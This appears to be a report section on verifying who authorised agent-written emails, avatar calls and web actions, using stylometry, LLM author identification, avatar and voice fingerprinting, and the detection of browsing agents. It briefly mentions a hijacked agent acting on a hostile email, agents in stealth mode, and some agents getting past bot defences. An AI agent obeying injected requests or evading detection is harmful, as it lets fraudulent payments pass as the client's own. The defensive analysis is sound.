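Nini and colleagues ran LambdaG, LUAR and several other programs on 12 collections of text. They trained LUAR further on each collection, then tested it both on the original texts and on texts with the topic words masked. The table shows the percentage of cases decided correctly in six of the collections. Half the cases in each collection were same-author cases, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

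| Collection | Average length of disputed text (tokens) | LambdaG | LUAR, masked text | LUAR, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 754 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Emails | 882 | 90.6 | 75.0 | 71.9 |
| Question-and-answer posts | 2,114 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 70.4 |
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 167 | 76.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| News articles | 942 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 81.2 |

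On news articles, LUAR scored 23 percentage points higher when the topic words were left unmasked. Journalists tend to stay with a subject, so the network may have matched articles by subject rather than by author. For the question-and-answer posts, the researchers removed this advantage by pairing posts by one author on different topics and posts by different authors on the same topic. Topic words seem to have slightly hurt LUAR's performance on these posts. Topic may not explain the whole gain on news, though, because LUAR was originally trained on ordinary text and probably handles masked text less well.

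The type of writing can matter more than its length. Academic papers were the longest texts in the table, but LambdaG did much better on chat logs less than a third as long. Academic style leaves a writer less freedom.

In the email test, LambdaG rejected 6 of 48 genuine samples and accepted 3 of 48 written by other people, which looks encouraging for Ben. But the emails came from Enron, the collapsed US energy company, and the researchers joined several to make each sample. Ben has to decide about a single email, which might be 100 words long.

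Within one type of writing, longer samples make identification much more reliable. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR had an AUC of 0.76 on single blog posts and 0.96 when it combined five posts. Barlow and colleagues scored LambdaG's likelihood ratios on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means that they carry no information. LambdaG with the shortcut scored 0.05 with 9,500 tokens each of known and disputed email. It scored above 1, which is worse than providing no information, when it had only 100 tokens of a person's text messages to learn from.

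Ben can collect plenty of Maria's old emails for enrollment. Combining several disputed emails is riskier, because it assumes that one person wrote them all. If an outsider slipped one fraudulent request into a genuine exchange, Maria's own sentences would help the request pass as hers.

### Short instructions: 64% and 38%

Requests to a chatbot are shorter still, and they probably resemble the instructions people give their agents. Patel and colleagues' ChatGPT test used 20 requests from each of the 1,034 users. Adding a measure of meaning to their word-frequency system increased the share of requests matched to the right user from 63.0% to 64.2%. But it also raised the equal error rate from 38.1%, the lowest they achieved, to 42.1%.

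A system can name people well but verify them poorly. In an invented example, one of Maria's requests scores 0.30 against her own profile and at most 0.25 against anyone else's, so the system names her correctly. But a stranger's request scores 0.35 against Ben's profile because both men asked for help with a spreadsheet. Any threshold low enough to pass Maria's request will also pass the stranger's as Ben's. When Patel and colleagues set the word-frequency threshold to admit 1% of strangers, it passed only 16.6% of genuine requests.

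Identifying the author also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. With 20 enrolled requests per person, the word-frequency system picked the right user 76.9% of the time from 100 people and 62.3% from 1,034.

The researchers could tell users apart only by internet address. A family or an office may share one address, and one person may use several. Patel and colleagues argue that these mix-ups made the task harder, so the true accuracy should be higher. But treating each address as one person may also have made the task easier. If someone keeps an address for only a few days, all the requests under it may concern the same piece of work, and the software could recognize the work instead of the person.

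The 38.1% overstates the risk from an outsider posing as Maria, because it counts every stranger who matched any of about 830 profiles. If the matches were independent, a stranger's chance of matching one particular profile would be about 0.06%. The real chance is probably higher, because some requests are so generic that they resemble many people's.

At the same threshold, the software would still reject 38.1% of genuine requests. A firm would need a one-to-one test to learn how far it could safely lower the threshold.

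### Naming an author from memory

All these methods compare a text with samples of someone's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no samples, candidate list or web access, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship ever became public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. One of the researchers, a former program co-chair of the conference, ran this test himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, and the weakest of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so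 for 5.4%.

Giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 76.1% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. The model therefore named the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews whose authors were on it.

Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the writer. On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time. The rate was 69% for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for people with none. Desai and colleagues also asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. More reasoning helped mainly with slightly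 familiar Reddit accounts, raising accuracy from 8% to 38%.

Maria runs a small business and publishes little, so a model asked to name the author of her email would almost certainly fail. A model might still be able to check whether she wrote it if Ben gave it her old emails for comparison, but Desai and colleagues did not test this.

Longer stories were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, with about 30 stories in each group.

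It is harder to tell how much of this ability comes from recognizing style. Scientists often cite their own work, which is an obvious clue. Of 1,559 signed reviews published by journals, 106 cited the reviewer's own papers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest. The 17% would be higher without the many reviews that a detector labeled as AI-written. Self-citation makes the task much easier, but the models can often identify the reviewer without it.

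Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers about language technology to test how much topic helps identify an author. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The general topic is rarely enough to identify an author. But the full text also contains the authors' methods, examples and citations, so the rise from 53% to 76% can't be attributed to style alone.

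The models' explanations suggest that they used both writing style and content. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from British spelling, slightly non-native syntax, specialist knowledge of a debate in economics, and the reviewer's statement that they were primarily a wellbeing researcher. On the ICML reviews, it tended to cite technical reasoning and references to earlier work when it was right, and more often cited the review's layout when it was wrong.

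Clues like these help identify reviewers because reviewers are not pretending to be someone else. The same clues could mislead Ben, because an outsider posing as Maria would mention her suppliers on purpose.

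## Does the fingerprint survive when software produces the output?

Most of the people in these tests did their own talking and writing. Maria might instead join a video call as an avatar, a synthetic face that copies her movements in real time. Software draws every frame, but the timing of each nod and smile still comes from her, so a verifier can search the avatar's movements for her habits.

An agent that composes an email has no such signal to relay. Maria may have typed one line of instructions an hour earlier, or set a general rule last month, and the agent chose the words that Ben reads. Unless someone instructs the agent to copy her style, traces of her can enter the email only through her instructions and her edits to its draft.

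### Who is moving the face?

Avatars have honest uses, such as video calls over a slow connection. But current software can animate a face from a single photograph, so an outsider could appear on Ben's screen as Maria. A deepfake detector would not help Ben, because it looks for traces of the software, and those are the same whether Maria or the outsider is moving the face.

Avatar fingerprinting verifies who is driving a face that is assumed to be synthetic. Prashnani and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 at the European Conference on Computer Vision. To build a verifier, researchers take recordings of many people and use each recording to animate many faces, including the person's own. They then train a network to give videos with the same driver similar embeddings, whatever face the videos show. Each face appears with many drivers, so the network cannot rely on the face to identify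 the driver.

The verifier can then compare a new video of Maria's face with the clips that she drove at enrollment.

The 2024 system located 126 points on the face in every frame, measured the distances between them, and learned how those distances changed over time. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had an AUC of 0.853. The system's developers also tried measurements of muscle movement, like those in the Zelenskyy model, but these smoothed out the subtle motion that separates one driver from another.

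Hill and Johnston showed in 2001 that people can recognize individuals from facial motion alone, when it is shown on a neutral animated head. Avatar fingerprinting works only if the animation software carries enough of that motion over to the new face.

### Subtracting one frame from the next

Chapariniya and colleagues dropped the facial points and trained a network directly on the video. Their system takes 64 consecutive frames, about 2.6 seconds, and computes a feature map for each one, which is a grid of numbers describing the image. It then subtracts each feature map from the next. If a number in the grid is the sum of a fixed part *a*, for the appearance of the face, and a changing part *m*, for its motion, then:

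(*a* + *m*₂) − (*a* + *m*₁) = *m*₂ − *m*₁

Subtracting each frame's features from the next frame's cancels out the face's appearance. Suppose one feature has a value of 7.0 for Maria's resting face, and the start of a smile raises it to 7.2 in one frame and 7.5 in the next, a difference of 0.3. If she drives another face whose resting value is 3.0, the same smile raises it to 3.2 and then 3.5, and the difference is still 0.3. The rest of the network condenses all these differences into an embedding of 256 numbers.

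Real faces probably don't cancel this neatly, since the same smile may move a wide mouth further than a narrow one. To measure how much the subtraction helps, the researchers trained the system with and without it. They used NVFAIR, the collection from the 2024 work, which has more than 650,000 synthetic videos made from recordings of 161 people with three animation programs. They tested on 35 people who were not in the training data.

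| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| One still frame | 0.610 |
| Feature maps, without subtraction | 0.649 |
| Differences between the images themselves | 0.861 |
| Differences between feature maps | 0.877 |

The network clearly identifies the driver mostly from motion. Adding appearance makes the result much worse, presumably because the network then relies partly on a face that is unrelated to the driver's identity.

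The 0.610 for a still frame is a little suspicious, though, because one frame should reveal almost nothing about who is driving if every driver animates the same face. Posture or expression might explain it, or the network may partly be recognizing which collection a video came from. NVFAIR combines two collections of actors' performances with a set of video calls, and Chapariniya and colleagues cite work by Sahadewa and colleagues showing that avatar fingerprinting models can learn to tell source collections apart instead of drivers. Subtracting frames would not remove this clue, since an actor reciting a line moves differently from someone chatting on a call. Some of the 0.877 may therefore come from differences between the collections.

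An AUC of 0.877 also means many errors. It corresponds to an equal error rate of about 21% if the scores for genuine and impostor videos follow bell curves of the same width. Longer clips raised the AUC, from 0.813 with 16 frames to 0.891 with 128 frames, or about five seconds. A video call lasts much longer, and Chapariniya and colleagues suggest combining the scores of several clips. This might lower the error rate considerably, but they have not tested it.

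### Animation programs the network has never seen

Ben cannot know in advance which program an outsider will use. Chapariniya and colleagues simulated this by training their system on videos from one of the three programs and testing it on the other two. The AUC ranged from 0.833 to 0.872, slightly below the results for the program used in training. But all three programs predate the diffusion models behind the newest avatars, and they may distort a driver's movements in similar ways.

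Results were much worse on a newer benchmark, WBA2026 ("Who is Behind the Avatar"). The verifier has to decide whether two clips have the same driver, even if they show different faces. The training set has 89,133 videos, with 201 drivers and 111 faces, and half of the test videos come from programs absent from the training set. *Unveil the Mask* (Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this benchmark that combines two kinds of model.

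One kind of model uses 106 facial points. For each clip, it subtracts the position of the face in the image, divides by the size of the face, and subtracts the average location of each point, leaving only how far each point strays from its usual place. The researchers then corrupted 60% of the data with noise and trained the network to restore it, which requires learning how different parts of a face move together. They trained a final layer to separate the drivers. The other kind, following Chapariniya and colleagues, uses frame differences on a close crop of the face.

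The table gives the AUC of each system on programs that were and were not in its training data.

| System | Test | Programs seen in training | Unseen programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapariniya and colleagues | NVFAIR | 0.869–0.902 | 0.833–0.872 |
| Their method as a baseline | WBA2026 | 0.844 | 0.520 |
| Facial-point baseline | WBA2026 | 0.804 | 0.529 |
| Ogata and colleagues | WBA2026 | 0.901 | 0.637 |

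On unseen programs, the frame-difference method fell almost to guessing. The different faces cannot be the main reason, because the same method reached 0.844 with different faces when the program was included in training. Ogata and colleagues suspect that models trained on video rely partly on cues specific to the programs in their training data. The video embeddings contain very little information about the avatar's face, so that doesn't explain the drop either. When the researchers used the embeddings to identify the face in a clip, they were right 2.1% of the time, against 1.3% for guessing.

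The researchers' own AUC of 0.637 beats the baselines but still implies an equal error rate of about 40% under the bell-curve assumption. They tried to prepare the facial-point models for new programs by altering the training movements, such as by stretching them in time, smoothing them, or adding noise. In one comparison, this raised the AUC on unseen programs from 0.611 to 0.627 but lowered it on familiar ones from 0.778 to 0.728.

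The two results in the bottom row also come from different combinations of models. Ogata and colleagues used facial points and video for the familiar programs, but only facial points for the unseen ones. Ben's verifier could not make that switch without information on whether the program was familiar or unseen.

People also move differently when they listen. With familiar programs, the AUC was 0.946 when both clips showed the driver speaking, but 0.845 or 0.881 when one showed the driver speaking and the other listening. A verifier that enrolled Maria only while she was talking would recognize her less reliably while she listened to Ben explain her tax return.

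A video-calling service could avoid some of these problems. If it renders every avatar with its own program, it can train the verifier on that program and enroll people both speaking and listening. Ben has no such control over a video from somewhere else.

Even a reliable driver test would show only whose movements animate the face, not when the person made them. The researchers made their test videos from recordings, so a recorded driver evidently works as well as a live one. An outsider might use an old recording of Maria to drive her avatar and change the mouth to fit new words. Chapariniya and colleagues did not test their system against attackers who try to defeat it.

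### A cloned voice with a driver

Voice conversion, the audio counterpart of a face avatar, makes one person's speech sound like someone else's while keeping the words and much of the delivery. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) asks whether a verifier can identify the real speaker.

Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, took recordings of video calls by 46 people and converted each person's speech into all 46 voices, including their own. This produced nearly five hours of people speaking in a synthetic version of their own voice and about 90 hours of them speaking in a synthetic version of someone else's. She then tested TitaNet, an existing speaker verification model trained only on real speech.

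TitaNet was good at separating a person's real voice from synthetic versions of it, with an average AUC of 0.98. A standard verifier did badly against the clones in ASVspoof 5, but contributors to that challenge had tuned their clones to fool verifiers, while Gerstner used a single unmodified voice-conversion program.

If Maria speaks through a synthetic copy of her own voice, the verifier should accept her rather than reject the voice as fake, and it should refuse an outsider who speaks through the same copy. TitaNet could not do this when Gerstner enrolled people with synthetic speech in their own voices. The model matched speakers by how the voice sounded, so it accepted other people who spoke through the enrolled person's voice and failed to recognize the enrolled person speaking through another voice.

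Gerstner also tried enrolling each person with a mixture of voices they had driven. This worked for some people, but for others the scores were consistently the wrong way around. She suggests that those people had either a very distinctive sound, which interfered with the model's scoring, or no distinctive way of talking.

She then retrained TitaNet on 40 of the 46 people to group recordings by driver instead of by sound. It did visibly better on the remaining six, whose voices were not in the training data as either drivers or targets. This suggests that some of a person's delivery survives voice conversion. But six people is a very small sample, Gerstner gives no overall error rate for them, and every recording came from the same program. Given WBA2026, it would be unwise to assume that the result holds for another program.

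Text-to-speech software can produce the same synthetic voice from typed words. No person then supplies the pauses or intonation, so the verifier has no driver to find. If Maria's agent writes a voicemail and has such software read it in her voice, Ben may hear a timbre very close to hers, and perhaps a convincing rhythm, but none of the sound depends on how she spoke that day. The emails her agent writes have no driver either.

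### Can Maria put herself back by editing?

Maria could leave a trace of her own style in an agent's email by revising it. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works with 81 people in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* Each participant chose six writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology. For four of these, they listed details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves. They wrote the other two without AI.

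The researchers used LUAR, the style embedding that Nini and colleagues also tested, to compare the texts. Of six embeddings, it was the best at matching participants' unaided texts. It picked the right author from 81 candidates 45% of the time, far above guessing but low enough to show how noisy short texts are.

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, recalculated the similarities from the study's published data, using one unaided text by each participant as the reference. The AI drafts averaged 0.498 similarity to that text, while two unaided texts by the same person averaged 0.701. Editing raised the drafts' average to 0.546, which closed only about 24% of the gap.

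In Baumler and colleagues' measurements, the edited drafts remained closer to AI writing than to their editors' own writing. A person's edited drafts were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to what that person wrote alone. This would be a serious problem for Ben's software, because when two clients edit their agents' drafts, the results may resemble each other more than they resemble what either client writes alone.

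The edits did, however, move the text toward the editor's own style more than toward other participants' styles, so people were not merely making the drafts sound more human. Some switched to British spelling, and others replaced words they would not use, changing "cozy" to "comfortable," for example. Typos and unusual punctuation made the text more similar to the editor's own writing in particular.

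How much someone edits seems to matter, though the researchers found no advantage in either concentrated or scattered edits. One participant's edits to an apology came to about 32% of its words, and its similarity to their own writing rose by 0.202. Another participant's edits to a set of wedding vows came to about 9% of the words, and the similarity fell by 0.029.

The study may underestimate how much of a person's style survives. Two short reference texts cannot capture all of someone's habits, and participants wrote them for different occasions than the texts they edited. But the 0.701 also compares texts written for different occasions, so the difference in occasion cannot explain most of the gap. A second style embedding led to the same conclusions.

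In another respect, the study's design makes the fingerprint more likely to survive. Participants knew they were supposed to make the drafts sound like themselves, and the researchers excluded anyone who never changed a draft. Someone who sends an agent's email without editing it would leave no fingerprint in the text.

The participants were also poor judges of how well a text captured their style. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with LUAR's similarity scores. On average, they considered their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

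Baumler and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People may remove the well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes, and miss the others. Or the embedding may measure features that people don't consider part of their style, in which case the participants didn't misjudge anything they cared about. In either case, Maria could edit an email until it sounded like her and stand behind every word, and Ben's software might still reject it. Such false rejects could be common, since 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to write this way in future when style was important.

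### When software writes or rewrites the whole text

Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to name authors, and the models did far worse when software had written the text. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, to sort recent peer reviews and papers into three groups. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models, named the right person in each group. For papers, naming any one of the authors counted as correct.

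| Pangram's label | Public reviews | Language-technology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.4% of 571 | 84.8% of 34 |
| Mixed | 23.8% of 218 | 41.1% of 56 |
| AI | 3.5% of 770 | 13.3% of 30 |

All the models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of the reviews labeled AI. For papers with that label, the range was 0–13%.

The three groups contained different people, which weakens the comparison. Well-known scientists are easier to name, and they may be less inclined to let a model write their reviews. The models also had no writing samples for comparison. A verifier with Maria's old emails might do better than 4%, but only if the new email still contained something characteristic of her.

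The models could recognize the software that wrote such text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But it almost never named the exact model if that model was new, doing so for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Ben's software could probably detect that Maria's recent emails read like Claude's. This would be very weak evidence of who sent any particular email, since an outsider can use Claude too. If the firm enrolled her agent's emails as samples of her writing, the fingerprint would partly describe Claude, and the verifier might accept anyone who used Claude.

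A better verifier could report that software wrote the email but that it can't determine on whose behalf. For Maria's honest email in case (b), that answer would be much better than "not Maria." Fable 5.2 sometimes gave a similar answer. When it declined to name a public reviewer, about half of its replies described the review as written by AI or with its help, and Pangram labeled 93% of those reviews as AI.

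To measure the effect of software on the same texts, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase each one twice, with instructions to keep the content and make the author's style harder to identify. They then used Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to identify each text's author. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications before and after paraphrasing, with the two rewrites averaged.

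| Type of text | Opus 5.5 before | Opus 5.5 after | Argon before | Argon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Paraphrasing reduced correct author identifications by more than 60% for private reviews, but by only 10% to 20% for stories and papers. A reworded paper keeps its research question, methods and citations, and a reworded story keeps its plot, and these can be enough to identify the author. Paraphrasing also did little to protect famous writers. For 34 stories by authors Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterward.

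The large drop for private reviews rests on 398 reviews by only six people, four of whom co-wrote the study. If a model recognized one prolific reviewer mainly by a few habits of phrasing, removing those habits would change the total a lot. The roughly 700 public reviews in this test came from far more people, and on those the models lost about a third of their correct answers.

An agent that tidies up Maria's own draft would probably do less damage than these paraphrases, because it would not be trying to hide who wrote it. It would still relay her sentences, even if it changed some of them. An agent that starts from "tell Ben to pay the invoice" has almost none of her wording to preserve.

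### Could ideas identify a person when wording cannot?

If paraphrasing leaves enough content to identify some authors, perhaps a verifier could ignore the wording. Desai and colleagues define a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organization. They define its prose as the words used to say it. A person or a model can produce either.

Frontier models are quite good at recognizing human ideas in AI-written prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the ideas as human in 99.3% of such cases. Its explanations, like those of other models, often relied on precise facts and technical detail as signs of a human source.

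But that group includes people's own texts that a model had only polished, sometimes changing as little as 2% of the words. It should be much harder to find Maria's ideas in an email that an agent built from one sentence. Fable 5.2 also wrongly attributed the ideas to a person in about 11% of the documents that were entirely AI-generated. A verifier for Ben would also have to establish that the person was Maria.

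Public reviews give a rough idea of how much content can help identify someone. Given only a paper's title and abstract, Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer for 2.0% of the reviews. In the paraphrase test, excluding reviews that Pangram labeled AI, it named the reviewer for 35.8% of the originals and about 25% of the rewritten versions. The sets of reviews were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that most of the correct answers depended on something more specific than the paper's topic that remained after rewording.

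Some of that is what a reviewer thinks is worth objecting to, which could be a real personal habit. Some of it is more mundane, such as self-citations, which should survive a paraphrase that preserves the content. Nobody has yet separated the two well enough to say how accurately a person's pattern of thinking alone would identify them.

For Ben, ideas have one advantage over wording, which is that they could separate case (b) from case (d). The idea of paying the invoice came from Maria in (b) and from a hostile email in (d). A test that could trace an idea to its source would be much closer to what Ben wants to know.

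A payment request contains very few ideas: a supplier, an amount, perhaps a deadline. Apart from the supplier's name, nothing in an email asking for $4,800 would show which of Ben's clients sent it. A scientist's review, by contrast, might make a dozen points, each of which narrows down who could have written it.

Ideas are also easier to copy than style. An attacker who has read Maria's emails knows whom she pays and roughly how much.

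Legitimate requests can also look wrong. If Maria changes suppliers, her first request to pay the new one will not resemble her past requests. If she told her agent to "settle anything outstanding," the agent chose which invoice to pay, so an email she fully authorized may contain no specific idea of her own.

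## Can an agent's actions be checked in the same way?

When Maria pays a bill on her bank's website, she types the amount at her own speed, moves the cursor along her own path, and decides whom to pay. If her agent pays the bill, there may be no email to analyze, but the bank still receives keystrokes, clicks and a choice of payee. Researchers have built fingerprints from all of these, mostly for people rather than agents.

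### Keystrokes and mouse movements

Software that recognizes typists records when each key is pressed and released, then computes how long the person holds each key and how long they wait before pressing the next one. Suppose Maria usually holds "e" for 95 milliseconds, give or take 10. If "e" is held for 120 milliseconds in a new sample, that differs from her average by 2.5 times her usual variation. A simple verifier adds up these differences over all the keys and gaps, and rejects the sample if the total is too large.

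Short typing samples are harder to verify than long ones, as with writing. *KVC-onGoing* (2024), a public benchmark with typing samples from more than 185,000 people, reports an equal error rate of 3.33% for tweet-length text typed on a desktop keyboard. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, tested four verifiers on 85 people who typed passwords of 6 to 12 characters, which are still longer than an amount like "4800". The equal error rates were between 14.6% and 27.2%, even when enrollment and test fell in the same week.

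In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned each stretch of 125 cursor positions into an image so that they could recognize mouse movements with a network already trained on pictures. The image is a grid in which each cell shows the distance between the cursor's positions at two moments, and the colors also show the cursor's speed and location on the screen. The best version had equal error rates between 0.59% and 12.70% on four datasets of 10 to 28 people each.

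The 0.59% comes from 21 people who used their own computers, and the network may have partly recognized the computer. Adding the path's position on the screen to a plain drawing of the cursor's path cut the error rate for these people from 9.85% to 0.82%. In a collection where everyone used the same mouse and monitor, the same change only cut it from 17.76% to 14.42%. In both collections, the training and test data also came from the same sessions.

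A phone's screen can also sense the shape of the finger, and its motion sensors can detect how the phone moves when the finger touches it. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined these signals and had an equal error rate of 0.27% with 38 people.

All of these systems measure how a person's hand moves. When Maria's agent fills in the form, the bank receives timing produced by the agent's software instead of by her hand.

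### What an agent's clicks look like

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that records every keystroke, scroll and mouse movement. Seven browsing agents and 56 students used it to book a flight, shop, and post in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 visits.

The students' pointers left a continuous path across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. The agents also differed from one another in how they entered text. The times below are averages in milliseconds.

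| Agent | How it enters text | Gap between keys | Time a key stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Types | 5.31 | 10.19 |
| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters and inserts the rest | 9.52 | 11.33 |
| Manus | Types | 1.39 | 52.92 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field at once, but types if told to | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.58 |
| Atlas and Comet | Paste | – | – |

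The students' times were much longer and far less regular.

These habits come from the agents' code. Browser Use, which is open source, waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond. The browser then delays and bunches the keystrokes, which probably explains why the measured times differ. Everyone who runs this version gets the same settings, so the typing rhythm can't distinguish Maria's agent from a stranger's. If the bank had enrolled Maria's own typing, it would reject her agent along with any thief, while enrolling her agent's typing would make it accept anyone who used the same product.

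The bank could learn that software filled in the form, and which software it was. Wang and colleagues computed 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse behavior, plus 418 details of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts. They trained a classifier to sort visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for humans. The table gives its F1 score, which combines how often visits assigned to a group belong there and what share of that group's visits the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

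| Features | Tasks seen in training | Forum unseen | Flights unseen | Shopping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.743 |
| Browser details | 0.822 | – | – | – |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.971 |

Using behavior alone, the classifier scored almost perfectly on familiar tasks but much worse on a task it had not seen. An agent behaves differently when it picks dates from a calendar than when it writes a forum post. The classifier can also choose only among its eight groups, so it would mislabel any new agent. Still, it detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's free bot protection fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognized Manus because Manus identifies itself.

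In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) studied six agents, some of them in a stealth mode meant to make them harder to detect. The researchers used the visitor's network address, the way the browser sets up an encrypted connection, and the browser's details, but not behavior. With all three signals combined, their classifier put 99.3% of visits in the right category. However, the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, so the test covered little of the variety among real customers.

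Stealth mode often made agents easier to detect. A reputation service flagged 98% of Browser Use's network addresses in stealth mode, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud version. Two defenses that let the ordinary version through also blocked the stealth version. Stealth mode in another agent, Crawl4AI, changed the browser's reported attributes to combinations that real browsers rarely have. But without a stealth mode switched on, the agents OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defense in the test when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could still identify both agents from their traces.

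In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined behavior with technical traces to tell six agents, humans and older web crawlers apart with 100% accuracy. Their classifier identifies which agent product is being used, but Maria's bank would want to know which customer is using it.

An agent on Maria's own computer does leave some traces of her. It uses her network address, and Fayolle and colleagues note that Claude's browser extension can inherit her cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor. These traces would help the bank against an outsider in case (c), but not against the hijacked agent in case (d), which runs in the same browser and has the same cookies.

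### Would Maria have booked that room?

Delegation might preserve a person's choices better than their movements. If Maria tells her agent to find a hotel, the booking may reflect her taste even though the agent did all the clicking.

There is good evidence that enough of a person's own choices can identify them. Kang and colleagues describe work by Crichton and colleagues on the browsing habits of 150,000 people over two years. Habits such as which pages people visited, and in what order, were highly distinctive. Combined with browser details, they identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869. Customers of a bank or travel site make far fewer choices there.

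To score a single choice, a verifier needs a model of what the person prefers. A common type gives each option a number of points, based on the person's past choices, and converts the points into probabilities:

probability of an option = exp(its points) ÷ sum of exp(points) over all the options

In this invented example, Maria needs a room for a trade fair, and three hotels have space. Her past bookings suggest that, for her, a hotel loses 2 points for every $100 it costs and half a point for every kilometer from the fair. Other customers care less about price, so for them a hotel loses only half a point per $100.

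| Hotel | Price | Distance | Points for Maria | Probability for Maria | Probability for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 2 km | -3.0 | 81.3% | 38.4% |
| B | $200 | 1 km | -4.5 | 18.1% | 38.4% |
| C | $400 | 0 km | -8.0 | 0.55% | 23.3% |

Her agent books Hotel C. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 23.3, or about 1/42, which is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong.

If the agent had booked Hotel A, the likelihood ratio would have been only about 2, because plenty of other people book cheap rooms. Reaching a ratio of 1,000 would take about ten such bookings, even if each one counted as independent evidence. This kind of model is therefore better at raising an alarm than at confirming that Maria is behind a booking.

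The alarm may also be false. Maria might be meeting an important client at Hotel C, or booking for a colleague with a bad knee. The model includes only price and distance, so it cannot account for such reasons. A richer model could include more of them, but many reasons for an unusual purchase are new and would not appear in past data.

It is also unclear whose preferences the verifier would be measuring. An agent that has learned what Maria likes might book the cheapest room every time, although Maria does so only about four times in five. Its choices would then fit the model better than hers do. An outsider's agent could do the same if it had her booking history. If Maria's agent has learned nothing about her, it may take the first hotel on the list.

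### A good prediction may fit everyone

Researchers have tested much richer models of individuals, called digital twins. These are usually language models that receive a lot of information about one person and answer new questions as that person would.

In 2024, Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that these twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a sensible measure because people don't answer consistently. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin gets 68% right, the twin scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85%.

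But much of this accuracy does not require knowing the person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Park and colleagues' twins scored 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added, while a model given only demographic information scored 0.74. Many people share Maria's demographics, so a verifier would have to rely mainly on the 0.09 to 0.12 that the interview and survey answers add. The twins did worst on economic games, scoring 0.66. These games involve decisions about money, so they are the closest of these tests to spending it, but they are still very different from paying an invoice.

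A model can predict a person's answers well without distinguishing that person from anyone else. As an extreme case, suppose everyone gives the same answer to 80 of a survey's 100 yes-or-no questions, and people split evenly on the other 20. A model of the average person will match Maria on the 80 and on about 10 of the rest, so it is about 90% accurate for both her and Ben. A twin that matched Maria on 95 answers and Ben on 90 would be only slightly more accurate, but it would contain information specific to her.

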